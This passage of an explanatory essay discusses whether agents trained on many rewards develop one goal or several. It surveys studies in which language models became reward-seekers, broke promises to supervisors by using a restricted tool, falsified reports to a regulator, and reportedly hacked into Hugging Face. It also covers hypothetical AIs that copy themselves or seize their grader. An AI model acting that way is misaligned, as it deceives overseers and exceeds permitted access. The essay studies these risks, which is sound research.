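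The deal has to be balanced, or one component might lose from it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore apply each concession with a probability chosen so that the agent ends up with melon as often as before. Suppose that without the deal the agent ends up with porridge 40% of the time, soup 30% and melon 30%. If the deal moves 10 percentage points from porridge to melon and 10 from melon to soup, the agent gets porridge 30% of the time, soup 40% and melon 30%. Its average water score rises from 1.9 to 2.0, and its average salt score from 2.0 to 2.1.

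Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge some weaknesses in the argument. It assumes that the components expect the same offers. It also assumes that they ignore the future whenever they consider a swap, but plan ahead when they make the deal. This would be strange in a person, but it would make sense if evolution or a designer had done the planning for the components.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) argues that an agent can avoid losing out without filling the gaps in its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers soup to porridge but can't rank melon against either. If it swaps freely between meals it can't rank, it might trade soup for melon and then melon for porridge, ending with something worse than it started with. The paper proposes that the agent plan ahead and never accept a result worse than one it could have had earlier. After giving up soup, it would refuse porridge. If it had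 started with melon, it could still accept porridge, so it hasn't formed a general preference between melon and porridge.

Planning ahead also lets an agent make gains that vetoes would otherwise block. An agent that has porridge and knows it can later swap melon for soup can accept the melon to get the soup.

The article illustrates the difference between choosing and preferring with a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. The article proves that this way of choosing never fills in the missing preferences if no new options appear, and can fill in only a limited number if they do.

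Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a loss when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides what is in two boxes. On heads, the first box contains hay and the second contains water and a carrot. On tails, the first contains water and the second contains hay and a carrot. The second box offers the same chances of hay and water, plus a carrot every time. But whichever way the coin lands, the mule can't rank the second box's prize above the first's, because it can't rank hay against water. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that in cases like this the agent should prefer the second box. If so, checking each possible outcome separately isn't enough to avoid losses.

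A person who reflects on her conflicting values might do something like bargaining. If she wants both to rest and to keep fit, she could set aside certain evenings for each instead of arguing with herself every day. She would then act more consistently, but perhaps not in the way she would most want. *Selection processes for subagents* (2022) suggests that if the brain does contain separate agents, making them all more intelligent and better at communicating might not lead them to pursue what the person would want on reflection.

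### Bargains as weighted sums

A plan agreed on by several parties is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other plan would make one party better off without making another worse off. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that if the parties have the same beliefs, an efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Components that had the same beliefs and agreed on an efficient plan would therefore act like an agent with one objective.

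The proof assumes that the agent can choose between plans at random. Each plan can be plotted as a point on a graph showing how much water and salt it brings. Choosing at random between two plans can produce any average result on the straight line between their points, so the outer edge of the possible results never curves inward. A straight line can therefore touch the edge at any point without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights for water and salt.

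The marsh, with its 4 units of water and 4 of salt, lies in one of those dents. Tossing a coin to choose between the spring and the salt lick yields 5 units of each on average, so the marsh is no longer efficient, and it doesn't matter that no weights select it. This argument works well for two people who each want only one of the goods. It is less convincing for a single body, which would get plenty of one good and none of the other from each toss, and might need some of both to survive.

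Fixed weights also fail when the parties have different beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting it equally gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

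No fixed weights would make the robot honour the bet once it had seen the cake. If the weights add up to 1, sharing always scores 20, and giving the whole cake to one person scores 30 times that person's weight. Alice would need a weight of at least two-thirds to get a red cake, and Bob would need the same to get a green one, but they can't both have that much. To honour the bet, the robot has to give more weight to the person whose prediction was better. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for sharing.

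The robot's plan as a whole still maximises a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob each expected at the start. But someone who saw only its later decisions would see its priorities change for no obvious reason.

Parts of one agent can conflict in a similar way. The networks in Dulberg's modular agents, for example, make incompatible predictions about what the agent will do next, so adding up their estimates could leave the agent waiting among four dishes.

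### Described as one, built as many

Describing an agent as maximising something doesn't explain how it works. Silver and colleagues accept that, in principle, a specially chosen reward can encode any behaviour. An observer could even write one for the agent with vetoes by recording what it currently has and giving it a reward of 1 for whatever it does next, but this would only list the agent's behaviour. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that maximising even a simple reward in a complex world would produce intelligence.

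We can just as easily describe an agent as a committee. Wentworth shows that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. An agent with one component might therefore appear to have several, or the reverse.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that saying a squirrel maximises a reward for "survival" doesn't explain what rewards it, or how to build a machine that would behave like a squirrel. This is a better argument than their claim that a single number can't represent an animal's goals.

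Knowing how an agent is built helps predict what it will do when something changes that a description of its behavior didn't cover. A single objective could describe how an ordinary mouse chooses between water and salt, but it wouldn't predict that destroying a few hundred brainstem cells could remove the salt appetite that aldosterone causes and leave thirst intact. An observer could write a new objective for the injured mouse, but only after seeing how the mouse behaved.

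*Selection processes for subagents* suggests why separate components might evolve. If an animal always needs food but only sometimes has to escape predators, it may be easier to evolve a separate system for each. A harmful mutation in one system would then leave the other working. Preparing to fight and preparing to flee at the same time could also save a few vital moments. These are conjectures, and the essay treats the existence of such components in the human brain as unsettled.

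One reader of the essay suggested that inner conflict might not require components. The future is too complicated to think about all at once, so a plan can seem attractive when a person thinks about one part of it and unattractive when she thinks about another. She might want to go swimming when she pictures the lake, then change her mind when she remembers how cold she will be when she gets out.

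## Do artificial agents trained on many rewards end up with many goals?

Researchers can test whether different rewards lead to different values more directly in artificial agents than in people. They choose an agent's rewards and can save copies of it throughout training, whereas they can't rerun a person's childhood with different rewards. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

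A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it by reinforcement learning on many tasks. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, or another model that checks an answer against a list of criteria.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) describes tasks that cover fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and caution, in twelve domains, including health and law. In one task, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes, which means updating the robots' software while most of them are working. An answer scores higher if it doesn't risk the whole fleet for appearances and states the remaining risk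 plainly.

### How grading differs from hunger

A model trained like this has many sources of reward, and each applies only in certain contexts. If shard theory is right that reinforcement builds separate influences on decisions, the model might acquire one set of concerns for writing code and another for giving medical advice. But its rewards differ from an animal's in ways that could lead to a different result.

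A model has no body to regulate, so it never gets full, and it can earn as much reward for passing its ten-thousandth test as for its first. An animal's changing needs also push it from one reward to another, whereas a model's developers decide which task comes next. The model therefore doesn't have to choose between writing code and answering a medical question, or learn how much one is worth compared with the other.

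Developers usually combine a model's rewards into one number as well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects for motives, uses the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model. Passing eight tests with a score of 3 gives a reward of 11, and so does passing five tests with a score of 6, so the total doesn't show how much came from each source. The agent could still learn different things from different tasks because the tasks look different, just as an animal could learn different things about salt and water from a common dopamine signal.

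Unlike a rat, which never learns how its dopamine neurons work, a language model can also learn that it has a grader, because its training data includes a lot of text about how developers train language models. On any task, it could therefore try to predict what the grader is likely to reward.

### Why variety could favour one general goal

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each without the other. An agent in a boat-racing game earned points by spinning in circles instead of racing. It was reward hacking, but it could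 not have been reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeker may notice that it could cheat on a coding test, but write honest code because it expects the grader to catch cheating.

*Physics of RL*, an essay on how such motives spread, uses a simple mathematical model to work out when reward-seeking should win. On each attempt, the agent either reasons about what will score well or relies on a skill specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score, and whichever currently scores better becomes more common. With only one task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and the specific skill doesn't catch up quickly. It can also win if the two start out equally effective but reward-seeking improves much faster.

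Training an agent on more tasks can favour reward-seeking. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 attempts in total. If they are all at one task, it could practise a skill specific to that task 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, it can practise each task-specific skill at most 100 times, but it could still practise working out what the grader rewards 10,000 times. If that practice carries over fully from one task to the next, reward-seeking gains a large advantage.

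In the essay's calculations, reward-seeking needed more tasks to win when it was rarer at the start. This relationship was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's initial frequency multiplied the number of tasks needed by about the same factor.

The result depends on assumptions that nobody has tested in a real model. Reward-seeking has to improve scores on average and carry over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The essay also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help an agent that is thinking about its grader, though it describes this assumption as probably unrealistic. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks. Varied training may therefore favour many general abilities unrelated to reward. But arithmetic is useful to an agent whatever it cares about, so learning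 it wouldn't prevent the agent from becoming a reward-seeker.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked it on several models and training methods. Even if the framework correctly explains why a trait spread, whether varied training produces a reward-seeker in a particular case still depends on how much reward-seeking improves scores there.

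The argument is much the same as for a person whose many kinds of reward all strengthen the thought of feeling good. But a language model can be trained on text about graders before any grader scores it, whereas a baby forms her first attachments long before she can think about feeling good.

The general goal might be something other than reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A model whose goal is a high score on its current task could behave the same way throughout training as one with a longer-term goal that high scores help it achieve.

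### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to help its users, as long as the grader rewards what the users want. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders. The method is a little like the revaluation experiments with rats, but it changes a belief instead of a bodily state.

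They began with matters of style that make no difference to how well a program works, such as whether it builds a list in a single line or with a loop. They generated about 4,600 documents, including news articles and textbooks, that described graders as preferring the single line. A similar number described users as preferring loops. One copy of the model trained on both sets of documents, and a second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

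grader gap = share of single lines when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy used a single line 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that followed the users' preference would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither preference would have a gap near zero.

Both preferences are necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. Something similar happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted that style.

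To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post on the same study, reports that a cheating version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less. Redwood had judged that this model had absorbed the cheating less thoroughly.

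The main experiment used copies of o3 that OpenAI saved while training it to be more capable, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership. So the later copies had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just more inclined to follow anyone's preferences.

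The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

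In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late copy already broke its promise about 87% of the time before training on any of the documents, so training it on documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion changed little. Training it on documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time. A second honesty test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

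These results are good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one training run. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of varied training, because the later copies had received more training but not necessarily more kinds of training. The strength of the trend also differed between sets of tasks.

Reward had not become the model's only goal, since even the late copy went against the grader about a tenth of the time. Højmark and colleagues allow that reward-seeking can depend on context, so a model might think about graders when working on code but try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation. Reward-seeking would then be one influence among several, which is closer to a shard than to a single objective.

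Meinke, who worked on the study, thinks models now fairly consistently become reward-seekers. He cites an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. He argues that training is very unlikely to have rewarded that particular action, so the models must have done it in pursuit of a high score. If he is right, high scores had become something like a value for these models, though a single incident can't show how common that is.

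### Results that point the other way

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This training did not make Olmo a reward-seeker. It may have been too brief or too narrow, or Olmo may know too little about graders. The rise that Højmark and colleagues found in o3 may also have come from some peculiarity of o3's training.

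Varied rewards can also improve a model's conduct broadly. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of computing. One received only standard tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of the training with their tasks on truthfulness, caution and the other traits. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

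In another version, the replacement tasks were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on code. Rewarding good conduct in one area had evidently changed something more general than the model's medical advice.

The model may have come to care more about honesty, or it may have learned that graders tend to reward honesty. A reward-seeker would also do well on any test it expected to be graded for honesty. The team found that a model with the extra training held up better when they later trained it to give unsafe medical answers, which might suggest a more settled concern for honesty, but they acknowledge they haven't isolated the cause.

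Researchers could use Højmark's method to teach both of Jagadeesh's models that graders reward deception while users want honesty. If the model with the extra training stayed honest and the other did not, the honest model would have learned more than what graders like.

If one general goal controlled everything a model did, its scores on different tests of conduct should rise and fall together. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this across a range of OpenAI models. The average correlation between tests was about 0.11, weak but more than chance would produce. The largest shared factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15 to 21% expected by chance. These results are consistent with a model having several separate tendencies, but unreliable tests would also lower the correlations.

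Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main result on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training examples weren't good enough to teach those models much and that newer models had less room to improve.

None of these experiments varied the number of rewards while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could train copies of one model on one, ten or a hundred kinds of task, with the same total number of attempts, and then measure the grader gap in each. If variety favours reward-seeking, the gap should be largest in the copy trained on a hundred kinds. To test whether satiation makes a difference, they could train another set of copies in which the reward for each kind of task shrinks as the model completes more of it and recovers after a break, as the reward from water does.

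### Keeping several quantities in balance

An agent meant to look after several things also has to keep them in balance for a long time. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could do this in very simple simulations. In some, the model had to keep one or more quantities close to a target, as a body does with water and salt. In others, it had to use a renewable resource without exhausting it, or divide its effort between goals that had no upper limit but brought diminishing returns.

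The models understood the task and often did it well for many steps, but then they tended to fail in particular ways. Some kept increasing a quantity that had already reached its target. Others stopped balancing several quantities and increased only one. Some began repeating a pattern from their own earlier moves.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that confusion alone doesn't explain the models' errors, because confused models should err in every direction and these erred as a maximiser would. This is surprising because many people assume such systems are safer than agents built to maximise something. But repetition might explain part of it. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and after a long run of moves that increase a quantity, another increase is a likely continuation. Researchers could test this by hiding the model's earlier moves and showing it only the current levels.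 If the levels still drifted upwards, the model couldn't be doing it by copying its earlier moves.

The simulations also make the task harder than it is for an animal. A rat doesn't have to remember to stop drinking, because water becomes less rewarding as its thirst fades. The models' targets appeared only in their instructions, and nothing made an excess unpleasant. Their failures therefore don't show how an agent would behave if its training had rewarded balance from the beginning. The latest version of the work dates from February 2026, and newer models may stay on target for longer.

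### The case for bounded needs

Roland Pihlakas, who led the BioBlue work, thinks developers should build agents with many needs, each of which the agent can satisfy. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents that maximise one quantity without limit. The standard example is an agent that uses up everything else to make as many paperclips as possible. Pihlakas argues that living things don't behave like this because too much of almost anything is bad for them.

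His proposal is close to homeostatic reinforcement learning, with a penalty equal to the sum of the squared gaps. An agent with gaps of 4, 1 and 1 has a penalty of 16 + 1 + 1 = 18. Closing the largest gap by one unit lowers the penalty by 7, while closing either of the others lowers it by only 1, so the agent works on the largest gap first. Once every gap is zero, it has no reason to act.

Pihlakas expects several benefits from this. An agent that has made the 100 paperclips someone asked for would stop, so it would have fewer chances to do harm. It should also have less reason to resist being switched off, because it has less to gain by carrying on. For goals without a natural limit, such as saving money, he proposes making each gain count for less than the one before.

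Bounded needs could also limit the damage when a reward measures the wrong thing. A reader of *Physics of RL* imagines an agent rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Its designers hope it will suggest some exercise, but it could score higher by forcing the user to exercise forever. More steps probably mean better health up to perhaps 10,000 a day, and a set point of 10,000 would remove the reward for going further. But the agent could still force the user to reach 10,000.

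### A satisfied agent can still build a maximiser

Steven Byrnes objects that an agent with modest wants may still create a more extreme agent. He imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every action slightly unpleasant. Once the bin holds 100 paperclips, the AI is too lazy to build a fortress around them, but it could easily rent a server and start a copy of itself without the laziness. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the chance that the bin still holds 100 paperclips, from 99.99% to 99.9999% and beyond.

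A set point limits how many paperclips the agent wants, but not how certain it wants to be of having them. If there is a 0.01% chance that a thief will take all 100, the average penalty is 0.0001 × 100² = 1. Cutting the risk to 0.0001% reduces the penalty to 0.01. Each further cut in risk gains less, but the gain never reaches zero, so a copy that doesn't mind effort will keep pursuing it.

Giving the agent more needs doesn't obviously help. Byrnes points out that the agent can attend to its other needs while the copy builds the fortress. An animal can't copy itself, so a thirsty rat has to stop eating to drink. This is one reason an animal's needs restrain each other.

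Pihlakas accepts that something like this could happen, and he regards homeostasis as one of several properties that a safe agent must have, not as a complete solution. But he disputes that the copy would have no downside for the agent. He argues that the agent would be responsible for whatever the copy did, and that a properly built copy would take all the agent's other needs into account. Thickening the fortress walls also becomes less worthwhile as they get thicker. And whoever asked for the paperclips probably wants to take them away and use them, so guarding them forever would defeat the purpose.

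These replies describe an agent that is well designed in other respects. The agent in Byrnes's story will remove the part of itself that would have restrained the copy unless one of its needs gives it a reason not to. If it cared about its effect on its surroundings, for example, the fortress would increase its total penalty. The safety of the design then depends on whether the list of needs covers every serious kind of harm.

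An agent that treats 99% certainty as enough would also avoid the problem, because it would have no use for the copy. But it would violate the independence condition, as would an animal that accepts only plans certain not to leave it without water, and no ordinary reward could represent the agent's preferences exactly.

### Needs that concern people

An agent could balance all its needs perfectly and still treat people badly. If it needs battery charge, a moderate temperature and 100 paperclips, people matter to it only when they affect one of the three. Having many needs did not stop the hungry female mice from attacking pups.

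An obvious response is to give the agent needs that do concern people. Pihlakas suggests goals such as preserving human autonomy and avoiding side effects, with penalties that grow steeply as the harm gets worse. The agent could then give up a little of one of these goals for something else, but large violations would be almost as unacceptable as breaking a fixed rule.

However, the squared penalty does little to discourage small harms. Going from no harm to 1 unit of harm adds 1 to the agent's penalty, and the agent would accept that to reduce a paperclip shortage from 4 to 3, which subtracts 7. How serious a unit of harm is depends on the scale the designer chose, just as the drive formula depends on how one measures salt. A set point for people's welfare would be even stranger, since the agent would stop helping once people were doing well enough and would count any further improvement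 as an excess. Rewards that level off without turning negative would be better, though the designer would still need some way to measure how people are doing.

What an agent comes to care about can also differ from what its developer rewards. An agent trained on many bounded rewards could learn to keep each quantity near its set point because it cares about them all, or because it has learned that graders reward balance. The second kind of agent would look just as moderate during training, but might stop being moderate when it thought nobody was scoring it.

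Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests a way to use satiation even then. If an AI turned out to want high scores, developers could give it them, provided this took few resources, and withhold them when they caught the AI doing something dangerous. The AI would then have less to gain from taking power away from its developers and more reason to admit what it wants. The plan has the same weakness as the bin of paperclips, because an AI that wanted to be certain of high scores for ever, rather than just a high score today, would still have a reason to take control of the grader.
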